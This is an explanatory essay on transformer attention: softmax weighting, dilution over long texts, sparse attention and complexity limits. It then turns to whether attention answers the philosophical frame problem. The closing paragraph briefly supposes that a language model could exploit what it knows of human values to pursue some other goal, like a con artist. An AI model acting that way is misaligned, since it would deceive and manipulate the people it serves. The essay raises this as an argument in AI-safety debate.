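A transformer represents each token as a vector. To update these vectors, it multiplies each one by three matrices (tables of numbers), which gives three new vectors called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. The queries and keys determine the weights the network uses to mix the values.

Take the sentence "The robot lifted the cup, and the spoon came with it." To update the vector for "it", the network does the following:

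1. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum is the *dot product*, and it is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.
2. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the key.
3. It applies *softmax*: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
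4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

With made-up vectors of length 4, a query of (1, 1, 1, 1) and only three of the tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| spoon | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
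| robot | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

The result is about (7.6, 3.3), which is mostly the value of "cup" with some of the other two mixed in. Even "robot", which doesn't match the query at all, gets 9% of the weight, because e to any power is more than zero. The network then adds the result to its existing vector for "it".

If Q, K and V are tables with one row for each token's query, key and value, a single formula covers every token at once:

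```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V
```

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With d = 64, dot products of 8 or −8 would be common, and softmax would give almost all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this stalls training, because small adjustments then hardly change the weights.

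The formula does not account for word order, so it would treat "the monkey ate the banana" and "the banana ate the monkey" alike (Courant, Edberg and colleagues, 2023, *Transformers and visual Transformers*). Transformers therefore add information about position to the vectors. A model that writes text also has to ignore the words after the current one. It sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

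### Where the matches come from

The network learns to match "it" with "cup" during training, without a programmer writing a rule for it. The three matrices start as random numbers. The network predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. If more weight on "cup" would have helped, the adjustment raises the score between the query of "it" and the key of "cup". It also raises the scores between similar words in other texts.

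Training works because the attention weights change smoothly with the scores. A slightly higher score gives a slightly different output, so the training algorithm can calculate whether to raise or lower the score. If the network picked only the top-scoring token, a slight change in the scores would usually leave the output unchanged, and the algorithm could not calculate which way to adjust them.

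A match can therefore be based on whatever helped with prediction, which may be grammar, meaning or position. Courant and colleagues give the example of a film review: "While others claim the story is boring, I found it fascinating." A network that learns to sort reviews into good and bad has to rely more on "fascinating" than on "boring", and the clue is that "others" claim the story is boring.

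The vector for a word like "it" may need to include both what the word refers to and which verb it goes with, and a single weighted average would blur the two. A transformer therefore runs several *heads* side by side, each with its own three matrices, and joins their results. The original transformer's encoder had six layers of eight heads each, or 48 heads in total, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers.

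Each layer's selection can build on the selections made in earlier layers. After the first layer, the vector for "it" may contain information about the cup. The second layer computes its query from this new vector, so the query can match tokens related to cups, which a query computed from the word "it" alone couldn't do.

### Dilution

Every token gets some weight, so a longer text leaves less for the one that matters. Suppose one token scores 5 more than each of the others. Its weight among n tokens is

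```
e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)
```

where e⁵ is about 148. The weight falls quickly as the text gets longer:

| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

To keep the same share of attention as the text gets longer, a token's lead in score over other tokens must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. This means an extra 4.6 points each time the text becomes a hundred times longer.

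*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that a standard transformer can't keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens as the text grows. If a head attends over n tokens and the gap between the highest and lowest score is at most δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. In any trained transformer, a single δ holds for texts of every length, because the vocabulary is finite and each layer turns bounded vectors into bounded vectors, however many there are. Every such network therefore has a text length beyond which no token gets even 1% of the weight in any head that covers the whole text.

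The proof doesn't establish that this happens at the lengths people use. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, and measured the gap in every head. The average gap was 5.7, and a head with that gap can't give any token more than 1% of the weight once a text has about 30,000 tokens. But the largest gap was 14.8, and a head with that gap could still give one token among a million 72% of the weight if all the others had the lowest score.

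They also trained a small network with one attention head, on sets of at most 16 items, to find the item with the highest priority and report one of its features. The network was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, which is barely better than guessing among the ten possible answers.

### Making attention sharper

One remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and sharpens the weights. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the weights were, but accuracy at 16,384 items rose only from 12.4% to 14.0%. The adjustment helped more when they trained Gemma 2B with it, improving the model's results on nearly all of thirty tasks that require carrying out an algorithm.

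Sharpening can't help when the wrong item has the highest score. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, repeated the experiment and found that the network had learned to favor some kinds of item by a few thousandths of the range of priorities. This made no difference among 16 items, but among thousands, the top items' priorities differ by less than that. Even at a temperature of zero, where the top score gets all the weight, the network was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The errors therefore came from imprecise scores as well as dilution.

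Mohsenvand then built a layer that compares the items' priorities with each other instead of scoring each item separately. Trained on the same small sets, the layer was right at least 99.95% of the time on sets of up to 16,384 items. But it stores information about every pair of items, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of items. A million tokens would take 10¹⁸ steps each time the layer runs.

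A less demanding remedy is to build the logarithm into the formula. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) introduces a softmax that multiplies each score by s × log n, where the network learns s. In the example with a lead of 5, setting s to 0.22 gives the leading token a weight of 0.62 among 100 tokens and 0.72 among 10,000, so its share now rises with length. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports tests of finding a password in a long text, in which this scaling helped with almost every method of encoding position, although some methods still did much better than others.

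Researchers' proposals for how fast the multiplier should grow range from √log n to (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top. In the table above, all the competitors are exactly 5 points behind, which calls for log n. If scores follow a bell curve, few tokens come near the top one, and √log n is enough.

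Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses one called entmax, so adding irrelevant tokens need not reduce the weight on relevant ones.

### The cost of comparing everything

For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head compares 1,000 queries with 1,000 keys, which makes a million comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a million tokens require a trillion, or about half that if each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens. This was manageable in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues were translating single sentences.

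Attention examines every item in the context window, but each one takes very little computation, and computers can examine many items at the same time.

*Sparse attention* reduces the work by computing weights for only some of the tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a learned selector for this in the model that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. For each token, the selector gives every earlier token a rough score and keeps the 2,048 with the highest scores. Ordinary attention then runs on those alone. The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

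```
I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))
```

The selector again matches queries against keys and sums the results over a few small heads j with weights w. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The selector has no softmax and uses short vectors and low-precision numbers, so a comparison takes far less computation than in the main attention.

DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention. It froze that model and trained only the selector, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict how the full attention distributed its weight. Then it switched on the selection and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens, so that the rest of the model could adapt to attending only to the selected tokens.

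At the end of a text of 128K tokens (131,072), the main attention handles one earlier token in 64. DeepSeek measured a significant overall speedup on long texts in its production service. It found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous model, and users rated the two similarly in blind comparisons. On one outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. Reading less is unlikely to have caused that gain, and the extra training may account for some of it. The whole procedure did little harm on average, but it could still fail occasionally when the one token that mattered was not among the 2,048 selected. Each layer makes its own selection, so a token that one layer drops may still be selected in another.

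The selector still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its computation also grows with the square of the text's length. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that when a model generates text with a long context, most of the time goes into the selector rather than the attention that follows. The paper proposes letting a layer reuse a selection made by an earlier layer.

### A limit that lost its foundation

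In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song seemed to have shown that no general shortcut exists. According to the summary of their result in *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025), if the numbers in the queries and keys can be as large as about √log n, no algorithm can closely approximate the attention weights in *truly subquadratic* time. An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its number of steps grows like n to some fixed power below 2, such as n^1.9.

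The proof assumed the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), which concerns a problem called k-SAT. The problem is to decide whether N yes-or-no variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition, or *clause*, in a list. Each clause mentions at most k variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies for it. Trying every setting takes 2^N attempts. According to SETH, no method is much faster once k is large. More precisely, for every ε above zero, there is a k for which no method can always solve k-SAT within 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

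The proofs in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), which came later, show how a puzzle about clauses can bear on attention. One of the steps between them is the *orthogonal vectors* problem. Given two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, is there a pair, one from each list, whose dot product is 0? To turn a puzzle with 20 variables into this problem:

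1. Split the variables into two groups of ten. Each group has 1,024 possible settings.
2. For each setting, write a vector with one position per clause. Put 0 if the setting already satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a pair of vectors with a dot product of 0. Such a pair never has a 1 in the same position, so one half or the other satisfies every clause, and the puzzle has a solution.

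In general, each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so checking every pair takes 2^N steps. A method that needed only n^1.9 steps would solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.95N) steps, contradicting SETH. Attention also takes dot products between two lists, the queries and the keys, so a fast enough method for attention would give a fast method for the puzzle.

In October 2026, SETH turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a time that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give as

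```
2^O(N log log N / √log N)
```

The exponent grows more slowly than N, so for large enough N the algorithm beats every bound that SETH allows. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(N) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's version without human input. The proof was checked with the proof checker Lean.

Alman and Song's theorem is still valid as an "if" statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer rules out fast attention. Fast attention may still be impossible, because the argument turns a fast method for attention into a fast method for the puzzle, and nobody knows how to do the reverse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new algorithms aren't known to give a fast method for orthogonal vectors either. The conjecture that this problem takes about n² steps is still open, so lower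 bounds for attention that start from orthogonal vectors can assume it instead. Chukhin also proved a version of the conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, which are much weaker than an ordinary computer.

The refutation has no practical use yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

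Alman and Song also showed, without relying on SETH, that an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √log n. But the scores then grow more slowly than log n, so no token can keep a fixed share of the weight as the text gets longer. The fast algorithm therefore works for heads where dilution has already flattened the weights, and the hard case is a head that has to pick out one token among very many. DeepSeek's selector avoids this difficulty because it only has to be accurate enough on the texts people actually give it, rather than on every possible input.

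### Do the weights explain the answer?

A model that gives one token most of the weight seems to have relied on that token. The weights in Bahdanau and colleagues' network often seem to explain its output. When it translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the weights matched each French word with the right English one, though the word order was reversed. Vaswani and colleagues also found attention heads whose weights seemed to follow sentence structure.

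DeepSeek's results provide some indirect evidence that tokens with very little attention weight usually don't matter much, at least after the model has adapted. The selector learned to predict which tokens get the most attention weight, and dropping everything outside its top 2,048 tokens did little harm.

A large attention weight does not always mean that a token is important. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token received 47% of the attention, though the first token is rarely that important. A likely reason is that the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still distribute its weight among the tokens. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can reduce a head's output, the first token's share fell below 5%.

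The weight also doesn't depend on the value. If "cup" had a value of (0, 0) in the example above, it would still get 67% of the weight but contribute nothing. After the first layer, a token's vector contains information from other tokens, so information about the cup can reach a later word through the weight on "it", even if "cup" gets no weight.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. They worked with networks that classify texts and answer questions, and found that they could often change the weights drastically with almost no change in the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that altering the weights for one text at a time proves little, because the network learned its attention weights together with the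 rest of the model. They also pointed out that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being the only one possible.

Both sides studied small networks with a single layer of attention, where the weights are most likely to be informative. In a language model with dozens of layers, the weights show where one head could have taken information from, which helps in guessing what the model used. A better test is to change the text. If a household robot's model answers that the spoon is on the table, a researcher can delete the line that says the spoon was in the cup and rerun the model. If the answer changes, the model was using that line, whatever weight it had. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the line or found the same information elsewhere in the text.

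## Does attention answer the philosophers' objections?

The idea that a kind of attention could solve Fodor's frame problem predates the transformer. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) used Baars's theory of consciousness to propose that the brain finds relevant information by letting many specialized processes compete for a small shared space. They thought Fodor had never shown why searching everything one knows must be too slow, and had wrongly assumed that a single central process must do the searching.

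Fodor wrote that a person's beliefs are "vastly too large a space to have to search" to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars considered three reasons this search might be hard. First, some problems, such as proving theorems in first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some"), have no procedure that always finds the answer. But that limit applies to a module with limited information as much as to a whole mind, and Fodor didn't find modules mysterious. Second, some problems take explosively more steps as they grow, but Fodor gave no reason to think that finding a relevant belief is like this. The third is the sheer number of beliefs, which computers handle well. In a sorted tree, each step halves the number of items left, so finding one item among a billion takes about 30 steps.

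This helps only with beliefs that the agent has stored. R1 has stored that the bomb is on the wagon, but it has to infer that the bomb will come out too. Shanahan and Baars set such implicit beliefs aside because they thought that how far a thinker can follow the consequences of what it knows is a separate question from how it selects what is relevant. A blog post, Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), objects that implicit beliefs are the real difficulty, since there are infinitely many of them. A robot that can deduce that the wheels will turn fewer times than the room has walls can also deduce that they will turn fewer times than the number of walls plus one, plus two, and so on. This is a serious problem for a robot that makes deductions first and sorts them afterwards, but Shanahan and Baars had a different design in mind.

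### The elephant in the inkblot

Their design comes from *global workspace theory*, which Baars had put forward in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. It works in a cycle:

1. Many specialist processes run at the same time. One might recognize faces, and another might plan movements.
2. A process that finds something competes to put its message into the workspace.
3. The workspace has room for very little, so most messages stay out.
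4. The workspace broadcasts the winning message to all the processes. Some of them react to it with new messages, and the cycle starts again.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls the second step's selection of what enters the workspace "uptake." It points out that the processes can together handle a practically unlimited amount of information, while the workspace can handle only a little at a time.

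Suppose someone looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. In the view Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor, a central process checks whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it reaches elephants. If each check took a tenth of a second, checking 1,000 shapes would take 100 seconds. In the workspace model, a separate process for each shape is always running. All of them check the blot at once, in a tenth of a second, and the elephant process responds most strongly.

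The same design could have saved R1. When R1 plans to pull the wagon, the workspace broadcasts the plan. The bomb is on the wagon, so a process that tracks which objects are resting on others sends a warning to the workspace before R1 starts pulling. R1 gets this warning without going through a list of facts about the room.

Shanahan and Baars then addressed the case that Fodor considered hardest, reasoning by analogy, where the useful fact may come from an unrelated subject. They looked at existing programs that search a memory for cases similar to a new problem. MAC/FAC (short for "many are called, few are chosen") first roughly compares the problem with every stored case, then carefully examines the few that pass. If each stored case had its own processor, the rough comparisons would take no longer for a million cases than for a hundred. LISA fits the theory best, because it searches its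 memory in parallel but works through the details of an analogy one statement at a time, as the workspace does. ARCS supports the theory only modestly, because in the worst case, doubling the number of stored cases quadruples its work.

They concluded that the workspace dissolves "the spectre of the frame problem". Their argument shows that searching a large memory can be fast. But ARCS finds candidates using similarity measures that its designers coded in beforehand, so people had already decided much of what would count as relevant.

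### How loudly should each process signal?

Conscious Entities makes a related objection to the workspace itself. If there is a process for every fact that could matter, many of them will be signaling all the time. The process that detects the bomb on the wagon then has to compete with the one that compares wheel rotations with walls. If the workspace admits only relevant signals, something has to judge which signals are relevant, which was the original problem.

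In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, and the workspace could admit the one with the highest rating. Suppose the bomb process gives itself 0.8, and the wheel process always gives itself 0.9. The workspace admits the wheel process, and the bomb destroys R1 while it is considering wheels. The design works only if the wheel process gives itself a low rating when wheels don't matter, so the processes still have to judge relevance.

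Dividing up the task does help, because a process can learn when to signal. It can lower its rating if its messages keep entering the workspace without changing what the agent does, and raise it if they often prevent a mistake. The process needs only a record of its past usefulness, not a general theory of relevance. The agent also doesn't need a process for every logical possibility. In a comment on the blog post, a reader named Lloyd Rice estimates that a person needs several thousand processes rather than millions, because experience limits what they have to detect. It is harder to see how a record of past usefulness would help with a new kind of danger.

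Shanahan and Baars also cite brain imaging studies. In one, words that people consciously saw activated widespread areas of the brain, while the same words, shown so that people didn't notice them, activated only areas involved in vision. This supports the claim that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but it doesn't explain how the brain chooses the right information to broadcast, which is what Fodor asked. A better test would be to build a workspace whose processes learn their ratings on one set of tasks, and then give it unfamiliar tasks. The design answers the objection if the useful process usually wins, but not if an engineer has to readjust the ratings for each new task, because then the engineer is judging relevance.

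*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) describes a workspace whose specialists are agents built on language models. Such agents can judge the relevance of a message they have never seen before, which the elephant detector can't do. But the language model is then what determines relevance, and how it does so still needs to be explained.

### Attention without a stage

Shanahan and Baars compared entry to the workspace to "an attention mechanism", but a transformer's attention mechanism works quite differently:

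| | Global workspace | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Processes with different jobs | Tokens, which all go through the same operation |
| Where the score comes from | Each process rates its own message | One token's query is compared with another token's key |
| How much gets through | Very little at a time | Some of every token, in proportion to its weight |
| What receives it | All the processes | The token whose vector the head is updating |

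The most important difference is in how the scores are set. A process in the workspace rates its message by itself, so it needs information about what the rest of the mind is doing. In a transformer, the score depends on both the token being updated and the token it attends to. "Bomb" can get a high score when the network is updating "pull the wagon" and a low one when it is updating "paint the walls". Training also adjusts all the scores together, according to whether they helped the network predict text. This gives the transformer a learned measure of relevance, which Shanahan and Baars needed but didn't supply.

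A transformer has no bottleneck that all information must pass through. Each attention head selects separately for every token, and the heads don't have to select the same thing. If Baars is right that a mind needs such a bottleneck to think coherently, attention alone isn't enough. A model that writes out its reasoning comes closer to having one, because it produces one token at a time and each token can influence everything that follows.

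### Nothing in the window is off limits

Fodor assumed that a computer can work quickly only if there is a boundary around the information it consults. A transformer with full attention has no such boundary inside its context window. Suppose a household robot's window holds a 300-page log. A line on page 2 records that someone left a bomb on the wagon, and the last page contains the order to fetch the battery. The line about the bomb can affect the plan directly, without a programmer having to decide that the planner may read page 2.

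Attention also avoids Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, at least for a single token. The network has a fixed number of layers and stops after the last one. The problem comes back when a model writes out its reasoning, since it can always write another sentence before it answers.

Dreyfus objected that a robot needs the context to tell which features are relevant, and the relevant features to recognize the context. Language raises a similar difficulty. Older systems such as Word2vec gave each word a single vector, so "bat" had the same vector whether the sentence was about caves or baseball. A transformer also starts with one vector for "bat", but it then adjusts that vector based on the surrounding words, whose vectors it adjusts at the same time. In "The bat flew out of the cave", the words "flew" and "cave" can shift the vector for "bat" toward the animal in the first layer, and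 the next layer works from the adjusted vectors. The network doesn't have to identify the topic as caves before it can interpret the words, and it has no rule specifying which words to use.

Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that this amounts to a new theory of how context affects meaning. *Contextualists* think the interpretation of any sentence can change with the context. Their opponents, the *semantic minimalists*, think words have a standing meaning and context matters much less. According to Grindrod, the transformer resembles both theories. Every word's vector changes with its context, as contextualists would expect, but the word can still have a standing meaning.

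Two of the opponents, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. Grindrod replies that if an artificial system works in the way they consider impossible and still has some of the abilities that communication requires, this starts to count against their argument, even if people work differently. The same reply applies to Dreyfus's regress. If recognizing a context always required recognizing a wider one first, as he argued, a transformer should get stuck, but it doesn't.

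Grindrod assumes that the vectors capture meanings, which he acknowledges is controversial. Dreyfus could also say that the network only reacts to telltale words. One could test this with the robot and the cupboard by keeping the description of the kitchen the same, changing only the sentence that gives the robot's purpose, and asking the model what matters about taking out the cup. Dreyfus's objection is weaker if the model picks out the right consequence even for purposes it is unlikely to have read about, such as checking the shelf for woodworm, and stronger if it succeeds only when the purpose comes with familiar keywords.

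### Help from a distant field

Fodor's isotropy covers everything an agent knows, but most of a language model's knowledge is in its parameters, not its context window. If someone asks a model about stars, the window contains nothing about algae. The model has to produce some words about algae, or at least activate the right knowledge internally, before attention can relate algae to the stars. Attention therefore explains how a model can combine two distant ideas once both are present, but it doesn't fully explain why the second idea came up.

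Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence, because a proof checker can establish whether a surprising connection works. A natural candidate is Anthropic's 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT. A Claude model found its core unaided, in a space of possible ideas far too large to search one by one. This is strong evidence against the view that a computer can't find a useful idea unless someone has narrowed down the options first.

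An original algorithm is weaker evidence about isotropy, since it may still be built from techniques that specialists in the same field already use. Fodor was interested in information from subjects that people had "previously assumed to be irrelevant". The clearest evidence against him would be a proof that depends on a tool from a remote field, along with a record showing that the model introduced the tool without anyone suggesting it.

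The record should also include failed attempts. If a model tried tools from 1,000 fields and one worked, its approach would be close to the "promiscuous" strategy of Dietrich and Fields. This would still answer Fodor if the model finished in a reasonable time, but it would suggest that the model succeeded by trying many ideas quickly, not by identifying the relevant one in advance. If models kept proving hard theorems but never borrowed from fields that experts hadn't already connected, that would support Fodor.

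### What attention leaves out

The context window limits what attention can weigh. If a robot adds 10,000 tokens to its log every hour, a window of 1,000,000 tokens is full after 100 hours. After that, someone or something has to decide what to leave out, and if a line about a bomb is left out, attention can't give it any weight. A supporter of attention can reply that people don't have their whole past in mind either, and that an agent can look things up in its records. But the agent then has to work out what to look up, which is the same difficulty as with bananas and mandolins. This is the best argument that attention solves only part of the relevance problem. Larger windows weaken the argument because less has to be left out, but no finite window can hold everything that a long-lived agent might need.

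Seol (2026) raises a different objection in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Attention ranks the items in the window, but it has no separate *gate* that can keep an item out or control when it enters. In the earlier example with "cup", "spoon" and "robot", the irrelevant "robot" still got 9% of the weight. With a gate that shut it out, the result would have been about (7.3, 2.7) instead of (7.6, 3.3). The change is small, but a long text has many irrelevant tokens, and their combined effect could be larger.

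Seol models the gate on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that, on one theory, send "go" and "no-go" signals to control which actions a person takes and when working memory changes. Working memory holds a few things and protects them from interference. In one experiment, some neurons in a monkey's brain stayed active after a target had disappeared, keeping track of where it had been. A context window, by contrast, keeps whatever has gone into it, including the interference. Seol concludes that a longer window gives a model more to consult but not a working memory.

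Seol is right about the standard mechanism, but engineers can add gates to it. Qiu and colleagues let an attention head reduce its own output, and DeepSeek's selector drops most of a long text before the main attention runs. These gates choose afresh for each token, so they don't protect a goal over time, as Seol requires. A model could still get a similar effect by copying its goal into its notes every few minutes. Even if the brain uses a separate gate, a network might learn to do the same job with ordinary attention weights.

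One could test this by training two models of the same size on the same text, one with a separate gate and one without, then giving each a task followed by a long distraction. If the model without the gate keeps losing track of the task, even with more training, Seol is probably right. If the difference between the models shrinks as they improve, the gate is useful but not necessary.

### Do neural networks inherit the problem?

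W. F. G. Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard argued in 1998 that neural networks still face the wider frame problem, although the logical frame problem came from writing facts as sentences. As Shanahan and Baars summarize the argument, any theory of the mind has to explain why thought is systematic. For example, someone who can think that the cup is on the saucer can also think that the saucer is on the cup. If a network can combine ideas this freely, the frame problem is as much an issue for it as for a system of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this paper and a 2010 paper by the philosopher Richard Samuels for the view that the problem arises for neural networks too.

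The philosophers are right that changing the format doesn't remove the task, because a network that can combine any two ideas still has to find the combination that matters. But it doesn't follow that the network can't find it. Fodor's argument for that conclusion relied on a boundary around the information a process can consult, and attention has no such boundary within the context window.

The harder objection is that nobody can state in general how networks select relevant information, even though they have learned to do it. *What active inference still can't do* notes that researchers generally accept that there is no comprehensive account of how agents determine what is relevant. The paper rejects the claim that active inference has solved this problem. Active inference is a theory on which agents act to keep what they sense close to what they predict.

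Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, warn that describing a model as a next-word predictor or a series of matrix multiplications doesn't explain its abilities. They also warn that test results can mislead. A model may get the right answer by a shortcut, and a mistake doesn't prove that it lacks an ability, since people make careless mistakes too. Finding a fact inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might read the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond understands it.

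They recommend changing the vectors inside the network and observing how its output changes. For R1, a researcher could replace the vectors that the network computes for "the bomb is on the wagon" with those for "the bomb is on the floor". If the model no longer identifies moving the wagon as a danger, it was using that fact. Repeating this for many facts and situations could reveal whether the model selects relevant facts by a general method or by a large collection of separate tricks that work for familiar cases.

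### Coping with the world directly

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, asks how a system that doesn't work by magic can respond to whatever is relevant in its context, and calls this difficulty the frame problem. He and Dreyfus draw on Heidegger, who thought that people ordinarily deal with things by using them, without first forming a description. A hammer already makes sense to a carpenter as part of the work, without the carpenter first examining its properties and concluding that it is good for hammering. On this view, the frame problem arises because AI researchers start from meaningless facts and try to add relevance.

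In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots that react to their sensors without keeping a detailed internal model of the world. Wheeler thinks this work points in the right direction, but Dreyfus thought that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features mean. A robot that always turns away from walls doesn't have to work out whether a wall is relevant, but it also can't learn that it should sometimes lean on one.

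Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described how experience shapes the brain's activity into *attractors*, patterns that a system tends to settle into, as a ball rolls into a valley from many starting points. A familiar situation then brings out a suitable response without the brain consulting any stored description. Wheeler separates the problem of acting well within a context from that of moving between contexts. For the second problem, he proposes a system in which each part influences many others and they influence it in turn.

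This proposal has more in common with a transformer than with logic. In a transformer, too, a token's contribution depends on many others, and the transformer's responses come from past experience instead of rules. So Heidegger's followers can't object that attention applies rules to isolated facts, but they can still object that a language model has only read about hammers and never used one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus never explained how familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant in a new situation, so his own account has the same gap he found in AI.

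Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, apply Heidegger to transformers. They think attention imitates the web of relations in which people find things meaningful, but in a "flat" form. Tokens relate only to other tokens, without the sense of time, mood and concern that people have. For example, if someone asks how Aristotle's philosophy was influenced by what he learned from Galileo, who lived nearly 2,000 years later, a model may invent a plausible influence because both names are associated with astronomy and philosophy. A person who knows roughly when the two men lived sees at once that Aristotle could not have learned anything from Galileo.

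They concede that leading models are less likely to make this mistake now, but attribute the improvement to added checks that hide the underlying flaw. That makes their theory hard to test, because any success can count as a hidden failure. They also claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer. It must produce a next token, but it can write "That can't have happened" instead of an answer.

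A fairer test would use invented people, since no added check could contain their names. The tester would mention in a long story that one philosopher died 200 years before another was born, and later ask the model how the second taught the first. If models regularly notice the problem, they are using time to rule out an answer, whether or not they experience it as people do. If they handle Aristotle but fail with the invented philosophers, Ackermann and Emanuilov's explanation looks much more plausible.

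### Does something have to be at stake?

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues argued in 2012 that a theory could explain how an agent keeps adjusting what it treats as relevant, but should not aim to list the relevant things. They called this process of adjustment *relevance realization* and compared relevance to fitness in biology. A thick coat makes an animal fit in the Arctic but not in the desert, so fit animals don't all share a single feature, yet biologists can explain how animals become fit.

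In 2024, Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others argued that no algorithm can determine what is relevant. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem before it can start, and the real world doesn't provide one. Something first has to turn a messy situation into a problem, and that step already involves picking out what is relevant. On their account, organisms can do this because they have to keep themselves alive.

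This is a good argument against expecting a programmer to define every problem in advance, but it is less convincing against learning. The algorithm that trains a language model has a well-defined problem, predicting the next token, but the trained network can deal with situations that nobody defined for it, as Llama did when it added a shoulder injury to a model of tug-of-war. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that people had already picked out what matters when they wrote the training text. But organisms didn't choose what matters to them either, since natural selection made survival matter.

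Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that relevance comes from life but thinks that language models can borrow it. In his view, values work as "relevance filters". A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry without having to consider everything that might follow from swallowing it. Evolution has built up many such filters, which direct attention to food and danger and away from everything else. Giving a robot a body wouldn't be enough to produce these filters, because a robot made of hard, inert parts needs little more than electricity, while an organism has to maintain itself constantly or die.

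A language model doesn't have to maintain itself, but Heylighen argues that it absorbs human values from its training text, and with them a sense of what matters. To show how much this narrows the search, he considers a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to compare, but a model that chooses one word at a time needs to compute only five million scores, 10,000 for each word. He credits attention with making these choices sensitive to the whole conversation, and concludes that language models have sidestepped the frame problem. But choosing word by word produces a good answer only if the model's scores already favor words that lead to one, so the reduction in search comes from what the model learned in training.

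Heylighen also argues against the *orthogonality thesis* in AI safety, which states that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips. He thinks a machine whose intelligence was separate from its values would have no way to filter out what is irrelevant and would run into the frame problem. This doesn't follow, because an agent can know what matters to people without caring about it. A con artist, for example, has to be good at noticing what his victims value. A language model could likewise use what it has learned about human concerns to pursue some other goal.

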